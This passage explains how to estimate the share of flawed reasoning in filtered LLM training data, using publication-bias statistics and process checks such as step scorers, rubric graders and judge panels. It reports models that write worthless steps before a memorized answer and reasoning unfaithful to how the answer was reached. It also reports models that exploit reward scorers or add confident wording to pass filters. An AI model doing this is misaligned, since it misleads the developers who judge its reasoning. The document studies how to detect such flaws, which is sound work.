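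Such estimates can be very uncertain. In the example above, assigning all 100 results to the curve with 50% power would raise the EDR from 26% to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on a few weak results. In Bartoš and Schimmack's simulations, the EDR estimate was typically off by about 12 percentage points with 100 significant results and 6 points with 1,000. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (2021) applied z-curve to studies of gambling products and estimated a maximum false discovery rate of 12%, but the interval ran from 2% to 94%.

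### How well the methods detect missing results

Schimmack, who co-developed z-curve, compared it with five other tests in a July 2026 simulation. He varied how large the effects were, how much they differed between studies, and how many of the significant results were false. In the conditions with publication bias, about 70% of the nonsignificant results were missing. On average across all conditions, no test came close to detecting the bias 80% of the time, a common standard for adequate power.

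The two best methods were z-curve and a selection model that estimates how much more likely journals are to publish significant results. The table shows how often each detected the bias in sets of 1,000 studies. "Abrupt" selection means that all nonsignificant results have the same chance of publication, as the selection model assumes, while "gradual" selection means that the chance depends on a study's power.

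| False share of significant results | Selection model, abrupt | Z-curve, abrupt | Selection model, gradual | Z-curve, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| 40% | 43% | 31% | 10% | 27% |
| 60% | 52% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

Schimmack therefore recommends estimating the amount of bias, with a confidence interval, instead of testing for its presence. But the selection model's 95% intervals contained the true amount only about half the time, compared with 97% of the time for z-curve's. When the selection model's assumptions roughly held, with little variation between effects, no false positives and abrupt selection, its intervals contained the true amount 94% of the time.

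The choice of method can matter a lot with real data. For a set of experiments on social priming (subtle cues that supposedly change behavior), the interval for the share of nonsignificant results that were missing reached up to 49% with the selection model and 86% with z-curve.

The simulation reused a design from an earlier validation of z-curve's intervals, so a comparison by someone without a stake in z-curve would be more convincing. Schimmack's finding of low power is easier to trust because it applies to his own method too.

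A March 2026 post on Replication Index argues that Morey and Davis-Stober's criticisms of p-curve don't apply to z-curve. Its detailed comparison came from the AI model Claude, which is weak support. The post also notes that p-curve predicted success for 91% of the replications in a large psychology project, but only 36% succeeded. Z-curve's predictions have also been too high. Bartoš and Schimmack applied it to two collections of social psychology results and predicted replication rates of 44% and 51%, but the rate for social psychology studies in the psychology project was 25%.

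### Sorić's formula and the correction for guessing

An outcome filter leaves z-curve with little to estimate, because the developer already knows the pass rate P, which takes the place of the EDR. Putting g in place of α in Sorić's formula gives

maximum contamination rate = (1/P − 1) × g/(1 − g)

This is the correction for guessing, written as a share of the correct answers. With a pass rate of 0.475 and a g of 0.25, it gives 37%, the contamination rate in the earlier example. The result is a maximum because the formula again assumes that sound attempts always succeed.

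Z-curve therefore solves a problem that the developer doesn't have, and it doesn't help with the hard part, which is estimating g.

### Turning attempts into p-values

P-curve needs a p-value for each question. A developer could get one by testing whether the model answered correctly more often than flawed reasoning would. For n attempts with k correct answers, the p-value is the chance of at least k successes if every attempt succeeds with probability g:

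p = Σ C(n, j) × g^j × (1 − g)^(n − j), summed over j = k to n

Suppose a question has four options, so blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that guesses on all 16 attempts should get about four right. The chance of getting eight or more right is 0.027, so eight correct answers would be significant.

This calculation needs the number of failed attempts, which a developer knows and an outsider can sometimes infer. An analyst who has that number has no reason to discard the nonsignificant questions, as p-curve does, because no journal has left them unpublished.

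The test also needs adjustment for small counts. Simonsohn and colleagues caution that p-curve doesn't formally cover tests based on counts, though their simulations with comparisons of proportions gave tolerable results. With 16 attempts at a four-option question, no number of correct answers gives a p-value between 0.028 and 0.05. If a model only guesses, about 72% of the questions with significant results will have exactly eight correct answers and a p-value of 0.027. The curve is then skewed toward high p-values, which could look like p-hacking. The developer can avoid this error by comparing the counts with their exact distribution under guessing.

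Using the wrong value of g is more serious. On the Date Understanding questions, blind guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, but InstructGPT's flawed attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of many such questions, and every attempt is flawed but has a 35% chance of success. Testing against 17% would give a significant result for about half of the questions, and the p-curve would be skewed toward zero even though the model never reasoned soundly.

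For problems with open answers, blind guessing is a very easy baseline to beat. If a guess succeeds 1% of the time, two correct answers in eight attempts give a p-value of 0.003, so almost every question answered correctly more than once would pass.

### The memorized answer

This wouldn't be a test of reasoning even with a perfect estimate of the blind guessing rate. The table shows five ways a model might handle a four-option question in 16 attempts.

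| What the model does | Correct answers | p-value against guessing | Flawed rationales among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 4 | 0.60 | 4 of 4 |
| Reasons soundly in half its attempts and fails in the rest | 8 | 0.027 | 0 of 8 |
| Uses a faulty shortcut that works three-quarters of the time | 12 | 0.00004 | 12 of 12 |
| Remembers the answer and writes worthless steps before it | 16 | 0.0000000002 | 16 of 16 |
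| Reasons soundly every time | 16 | 0.0000000002 | 0 of 16 |

The last two rows have the same p-value, although their contamination rates are 100% and 0%. The memorized answer also gets a far smaller p-value than the question with eight sound rationales. A developer who kept only the questions with the smallest p-values could therefore end up with more flawed rationales.

If a model had memorized the answer to every question in a data set, the p-curve would be as strong as 16 attempts could make it, even if every rationale were worthless. The model would really be beating guessing, just as the group that ate eggs really did get healthier. The same problem can arise without exact memorization, because an educated guess made before any reasoning can also beat blind guessing.

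In principle, setting g to the rate at which the model actually answers correctly without sound reasoning would solve this. For a memorized answer, g is 1, so 16 correct answers would no longer be surprising. But finding that rate for each question is as hard as identifying which correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

A poor result is more informative. If a model's answers to multiple-choice questions look like guesses, most of its correct answers probably rest on flawed reasoning. With a pass rate of 25.5% and a g of 25%, the formula above gives a contamination rate of 97%. But the developer doesn't need a p-curve to see this, because comparing the overall pass rate with 25% is enough.

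### The caliper test

The caliper test looks for a sudden change at the significance threshold by comparing the number of results just above it with the number just below. In an example from Replication Index, a 10% caliper around a z-score of 1.96 compares results from 1.764 to 1.96 with results from 1.96 to 2.156. If journals ignore significance, the two groups should be about the same size, and the chance that 40 or more of 60 results would fall above the threshold is under 1%. Gerber and Malhotra introduced the test in 2008 to study political science journals, and in two leading ones they found an imbalance that chance would produce about once in 32 billion times.

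The test needs no estimate of power or of the average effect. It also has an advantage over funnel plots, because differences between small and large studies can change the overall distribution of z-scores but are unlikely to create a sharp break at 1.96 (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025). The break can also occur at thresholds other than significance. In the 37 trials on comparing people with others, it was mainly at zero, because negative results were missing.

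The width of the caliper is a compromise, because a narrow one contains few results and can miss real selection, while in a wide one an ordinary slope in the distribution can look like a jump. Schimmack adds that the test doesn't measure how much bias there is overall, and that in a very large data set even a trivial jump can be statistically significant.

### Filters with a graded score

The caliper test can't work on a plain answer match, because every answer either matches or fails, and no failure falls just below the threshold. If the correct answer is 28, an answer of 27 isn't almost correct, and it may come from much worse reasoning than an answer of 280.

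Some filters do use a graded score. A developer might keep solutions that score at least 0.80 from a *reward model*, a model trained to rate answers. Others might require a certain share of attempts to agree on an answer, or a program to pass a certain share of its tests. With these filters, a developer can count the solutions that fall just short of the cutoff.

Applying a cutoff of 0.80 once to finished solutions creates no jump in the full sample's scores. The scores were already fixed, so about as many solutions should fall just below 0.80 as just above it. The kept set has no scores below 0.80, which lets an outsider locate the cutoff but not judge the reasoning.

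A jump in the full sample would be more interesting. Suppose 60 solutions score between 0.80 and 0.82, and only 30 score between 0.78 and 0.80. The model, or a program around it, may have revised solutions until they passed. Training that rewards any score above 0.80 equally could have a similar effect. This is the closest equivalent to p-hacking in reasoning data, and the caliper test could detect it if the developer saved the scores of rejected solutions.

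A jump wouldn't show that the solutions are flawed, because a revision may fix a missing step or only add confident wording that raises the reward model's score. The developer would have to read solutions on both sides of the cutoff to find out. Flawed solutions could also be present without a jump, because a reward model may give a fluent but flawed solution a score of 0.95, far from the cutoff.

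The test suits some scores better than others:

- *Share of tests passed.* A correct program passes all its tests, so a large group with perfect scores is normal. Comparing programs that pass ten of ten tests with those that pass nine would give a false alarm.
- *Share of attempts that agree.* Suppose a developer makes 16 attempts per question and keeps the question if at least eight agree. An unusual excess of questions with exactly eight could show that someone resampled the near misses. But agreement says little about soundness.

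### A p-curve for scores of the reasoning

P-curve's logic could work better on scores of the reasoning itself. The method depends on knowing how p-values are distributed when there is no effect. Statisticians can derive that distribution mathematically for drugs that have no effect, but they can't derive the distribution of scores for flawed rationales. A developer would have to estimate it by scoring examples of them.

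One way to get a p-value for each rationale would be to collect flawed rationales that passed the outcome filter and score them with a process check. A new rationale's p-value would be the share of the known flawed rationales that score at least as high. If new flawed rationales resemble the known ones, their p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while sound rationales should mostly have p-values near zero.

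Suppose 150 of 1,000 new rationales have p-values above 0.5. About half of all flawed rationales should fall in that range, so the set contains roughly 300 flawed ones, a contamination rate of 30%. If some of the 150 are sound, this estimate is too high.

This method would give a low score to a memorized answer with worthless steps if the process check detects that they are worthless. But people would first have to read enough kept rationales to find a representative set of flawed ones. Like the correction for guessing, the method would therefore mainly help with later batches from the same model and similar questions. People would also have to recalibrate it after further training, because a model that learns to score well on the process check will produce flawed rationales that score higher than the old examples.

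## What do direct checks of the reasoning find, and what do they miss?

None of the publication-bias tests can measure contamination unless someone has read some of the reasoning. People can't read millions of rationales, so developers have models do most of this work by answering follow-up questions, comparing rationales in pairs, grading them against a rubric or scoring each step. These process checks catch many flaws that an outcome filter accepts, but they miss others and reject some sound reasoning. A developer who measures those errors can still get a usable estimate of the contamination rate.

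### Follow-up questions about every option

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, describe a check for multiple-choice questions called CREST. It works like this:

1. The model writes 16 rationales for each question and gives an answer after each one.
2. For every answer option, the model sees the rationale again and says whether that option is correct.
3. A rationale stays in the training set if its original answer was right and it led to no more than a set number of wrong follow-up answers.
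4. The model trains on those rationales, and then trains further to prefer rationales that did well on the questions over rationales that did worse.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training. ReClor contains logic problems from graduate entrance exams, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Training data | ReClor | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
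| Rationales that pass an outcome filter | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Rationales that also pass the follow-up filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| The same, plus preference training | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Correct answers without rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

The follow-up filter helped a little on all three data sets even though it left less data. But on ReClor, training on answers alone worked much better than any method that used rationales, so accuracy there is a poor measure of reasoning quality. GPT-4o also rated 100 ReClor rationales from each model, and gave those from the full method a higher average score for logical correctness (3.51) than those from the outcome filter (3.17).

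The follow-up questions may mostly test a rationale's conclusion. If a rationale ends with "so the answer is B", the model can answer every follow-up correctly without using the steps before it. A result from Lee and colleagues suggests this happens often. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that just follows a wrong conclusion will get two follow-ups wrong (the ones about the chosen option and the correct option) and three right. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales scored exactly three. A rationale that gives a memorized correct answer after worthless steps could therefore get a perfect score.

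### Choosing the better of two rationales

REPS, Kawabata and Sugawara's method, runs a knockout tournament among eight rationales that reached the correct answer to the same question. In each match, the model that wrote the rationales compares two of them five times, alternating their order, and the one it picks more often advances. The winners serve as good examples for training a *verifier*, a model that scores solutions.

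Kawabata and Sugawara tested the verifiers on five solutions per question. One had a valid rationale and the correct answer, two had the correct answer but an invalid rationale, and two had the wrong answer. Picking at random would find the valid one 20% of the time.

| Good examples used to train the verifier | ARC | DROP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rationale with the correct answer | 39% | 36% | 30% |
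| Tournament winners | 53% | 41% | 39% |

The tournament clearly helped, although on two of the three data sets the verifier still chose a bad solution more often than not. Final-answer accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4 judged which rationales were valid, and it also made errors. Of 100 rationales it rejected on each data set, the researchers found nothing wrong with 7 on ARC and 10 on DROP.

As the researchers increased the number of candidates from 4 to 64 and the comparisons per match from 3 to 20, the winning rationales became longer and the resulting verifiers less accurate. The model apparently had a slight bias toward long rationales, which every extra round amplified.

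A tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is flawed. In a separate experiment on StrategyQA, GPT-4 checked up to 20 attempts per question and found no valid rationale for 285 of 1,603 training questions. Pairwise comparison can find the best available rationale for such a question, but it can't show that the question should be left out.

*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) also asks a model whether its own rationale is correct, and uses the probability it gives to "true" as a score. On GPQA, rationales were often flawed even when the answer was correct and most attempts agreed on it, so agreement between attempts doesn't reliably indicate sound reasoning. The model's confidence in the rationale was a better guide, though it can't reveal a mistake when the model gives the flawed rationale a high score. Training Llama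 3.1 8B to prefer high-confidence rationales gave 35.5% accuracy on held-out GPQA questions, compared with 33.7% after training on agreement. On the hardest MATH problems, training on confidence did slightly worse (24.6% compared with 25.1%).

### Grading against a rubric

Mang and colleagues give the grader a ten-point rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubrics, which should apply to any valid method. A rubric might require a solution to rule out a zero denominator, or to prove a pattern instead of testing three cases. Gemini then scores many solutions against the rubrics, and a model with 4 billion parameters learns to reproduce the scores. During reinforcement learning, this small model's score replaces the check on the final answer.

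Mang and colleagues measured the result with Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME, this share was 26.7% after training on correct answers and 62.6% after training on rubric scores. Solutions with miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

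Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the training scores and judged the final solutions, so errors it tends to miss could go undetected at every stage. The counts of error types also exclude solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, which are the cases where a rubric can't help.

The human labels show a smaller improvement. Annotators found flaws in 33% of the correct solutions from the rubric-trained model (153 of 457) and 38% of those from the model trained on answers, a difference that chance could explain. However, with four attempts per question, the rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions with correct answers, compared with 251 for the other model. Rubric training seems to have increased the number of sound solutions more than it reduced the flawed share. Contamination may have fallen by more than the labels show, because the annotators also counted harmless slips,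 which had become more common.

The rubric score worked better as a filter than two other detectors, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. The rubric model scored 0.69, a small general model given a list of common flaws scored 0.55, and a step-scoring model scored 0.38. Still, 17.6% of solutions with a perfect rubric score were flawed.

### Step scorers and critics

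A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. A general model can do a similar job as a *critic* if a prompt asks it to look for mistakes. Researchers often test both on ProcessBench, the collection that Zheng and colleagues labeled by hand, where a checker must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is also called F1, but as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, it is computed from the accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and on sound ones (b):

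F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker scores zero if it accepts everything or rejects everything. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares many checkers. This selection shows their results on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and their average over all four parts.

| Checker | Found the first error | Accepted sound solutions | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (critic) | 75% | 92% | 82 | 87.9 |
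| GPRM, 14 billion parameters (step scorer) | 73% | 78% | 75 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion (step scorer) | 69% | 80% | 74 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (critic) | 19% | 96% | 32 | 45.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion (step scorer) | 14% | 73% | 24 | 31.5 |

o1-mini, a general model from 2024, scored best. The comparison includes none of the leading models of 2026, which would probably do better. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, for example, rarely rejected a sound solution but found the first error in fewer than one in five flawed solutions.

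GPRM reads the whole solution before judging a step. It checks whether the step is valid, fits with earlier steps, helps answer the question and holds up given the later steps. A version of the scorer flagged the wrong step in 38% of cases without the later steps, compared with 16% when it had access to them. This is partly because long rationales contain detours that the model later corrects, and a scorer that reads only up to the detour can mistake it for the fatal error.

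Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build such corrections into the score. Their model tracks v, the probability that the argument is currently valid. For each step, it estimates the chance of breaking a valid argument and the chance of repairing a broken one:

new v = old v × (1 − break) + (1 − old v) × repair

If v is 0.9 and the next step has a 50% chance of breaking the argument and a 10% chance of repairing it, v falls to 0.46. The model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench when trained on both human labels for individual steps and labels for final answers, and 56.2 when trained on answer labels alone. Its ability to pick a correct solution from many attempts barely changed (74.4% and 74.2%). A scorer can therefore be good at predicting correct answers but much worse at finding bad steps. In a kept set, only the ability to find bad steps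 matters, because every answer is correct.

Step scorers can also reward text that merely looks like good reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two scorers on altered solutions. Both correctly ignored changes in wording, but the Qwen scorer failed to penalize reasoning that belonged to a different question, and the Skywork scorer was weak at detecting made-up reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers in the same study also trained a model to maximize a step scorer's reward. Rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. A test on ordinary solutions may therefore miss weaknesses that training exploits.

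### Proof checkers and valid but unfaithful rationales

A proof checker such as Lean is far stricter than a model, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language. But someone must translate the question into that language, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation is right. Suppose the question is to find the smallest number with some property, and the formal statement is only that 12 has the property. A correct proof of that statement doesn't show that 12 is the smallest.

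Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. The review also cites a system by Chen and colleagues that translates answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

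Checking a formal proof also verifies only the proof, so an ordinary written rationale that accompanies it in the training data can still be flawed. To rule that out, the developer would have to train on the formal proof instead or check that each written step matches it.

Even a perfect check of the steps can't detect that a valid rationale is unfaithful. A step scorer, a rubric and a proof checker should all accept 3 × 6 = 18 from the model that copied its answer from a note. Only an experiment on the model, such as removing the note, could reveal the copying.

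### Nine judges with about two votes

Asking several models to judge each rationale is a good way to reduce mistakes only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The label that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

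If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a panel of k judges has roughly the value of this many independent ones:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72.0%, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Established methods for combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

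The exact figure may not apply to mathematical reasoning, because many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority of people. But there is some reason to expect shared mistakes in mathematics as well. Mang and colleagues chose questions that a small model had solved only by flawed reasoning, and much stronger models often made unjustified steps on them too. A judge may easily accept a shortcut that it would have taken itself.

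### Estimating contamination with an imperfect judge

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of flawed rationales that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound rationales that it accepts. The flagged rationales are a mixture of real flaws and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

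Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of a kept set. The estimated contamination rate is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%. Out of 1,000 rationales, about 167 are flawed, and the judge flags 117 of them along with 83 sound ones. Removing all 200 leaves 800 rationales, of which 50, or 6.25%, are flawed.

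Mang and colleagues' data show how much the correction can matter. On correct-answer solutions, Gemini's sensitivity was 97% (295 of 304 flawed solutions) and its specificity was 83% (462 of 555 sound ones). The annotators considered 93 of the 388 flagged solutions sound, although the paper describes Gemini's false accusations as very few. On MATH, Gemini flagged 30% of the solutions but the annotators found flaws in only 14%, so false alarms outnumbered real flaws. With the sensitivity and specificity from the other three data sets, the formula lowers the estimate from 30% to 18%, much closer to the annotators' 14%.

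The developer must measure a judge's sensitivity on flawed rationales that have correct answers. Most flawed solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, which makes them easier to reject. In the extreme case, a judge that solves the problem itself and compares final answers would catch every flawed solution with a wrong answer but none in a kept set, where all the answers are correct.

A less extreme judge can also produce a misleading estimate. Suppose it catches 95% of flawed rationales with wrong answers but only 40% of those with correct answers. On a test set where 80% of the flawed rationales have wrong answers, its sensitivity would appear to be 84%. If it then flagged 20% of a kept set, with a specificity of 0.9, the formula would give a contamination rate of 13.5%. The correct rate is 33%, because the kept set contains only correct answers and the judge's sensitivity there is 40%.

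A judge's error rates also change with the model being judged and the difficulty of the question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a model judged answers without seeing a reference answer. The share of wrong responses that it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures concern final answers, but a judge of reasoning could have the same problem. A developer should therefore measure the judge's errors on rationales from the current model, separately for easy and hard questions.

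### Designing an audit

The best evidence comes from having people read a random sample of the reasoning. Before they start, the developer should write down what counts as a flaw, including how to treat harmless slips and missing justifications. Deciding afterward to excuse missing justifications could remove more than half of the failures that Mang and colleagues sorted.

The sample should cover questions with low, middling and high pass rates, as in the earlier invented audit, which gave a contamination rate of 13% with a 95% interval of about 9% to 17%. Reading one rationale from each of many questions is better than reading several from each of a few, because attempts at the same question often share a flaw. If the correlation within questions is 0.5, then by the formula for judges, 300 rationales taken five each from 60 questions give only about as much information as 100 independent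 ones.

The interval matters most when the audit finds no flaws. If reviewers find none in 300 independent rationales, the upper 95% limit on the contamination rate is about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no flaws only about 5% of the time. In a data set the size of Nemotron-Math, 1% would be 75,000 flawed rationales. If the reviewers miss 30% of flaws, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

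A model judge can make the reading more efficient. The developer runs the judge on the whole kept set, and people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged rationales. In the example with 20% flagged, they should find flaws in about 58% of the flagged sample and 6% of the unflagged one. Weighting these rates by 20% and 80% gives the overall rate of 16.7% without using error rates measured on another data set. Reading only flagged rationales would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the flaws it missed.

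The developer should also keep the discarded set and the number of attempts at each question, because estimating g and finding bad reference answers both require reading some of the failures.

The study of publication bias encourages both keeping the failures and fixing the definition in advance. Researchers register trials before they begin so that others can find out about the ones that are never published. They specify their analyses in advance so that they can't adjust them until the result looks good. Schimmack's advice to estimate the amount of bias with an interval, instead of only testing for its presence, also applies here. Sampling by pass rate comes from survey research, and the correction for an imperfect judge is the one epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test.
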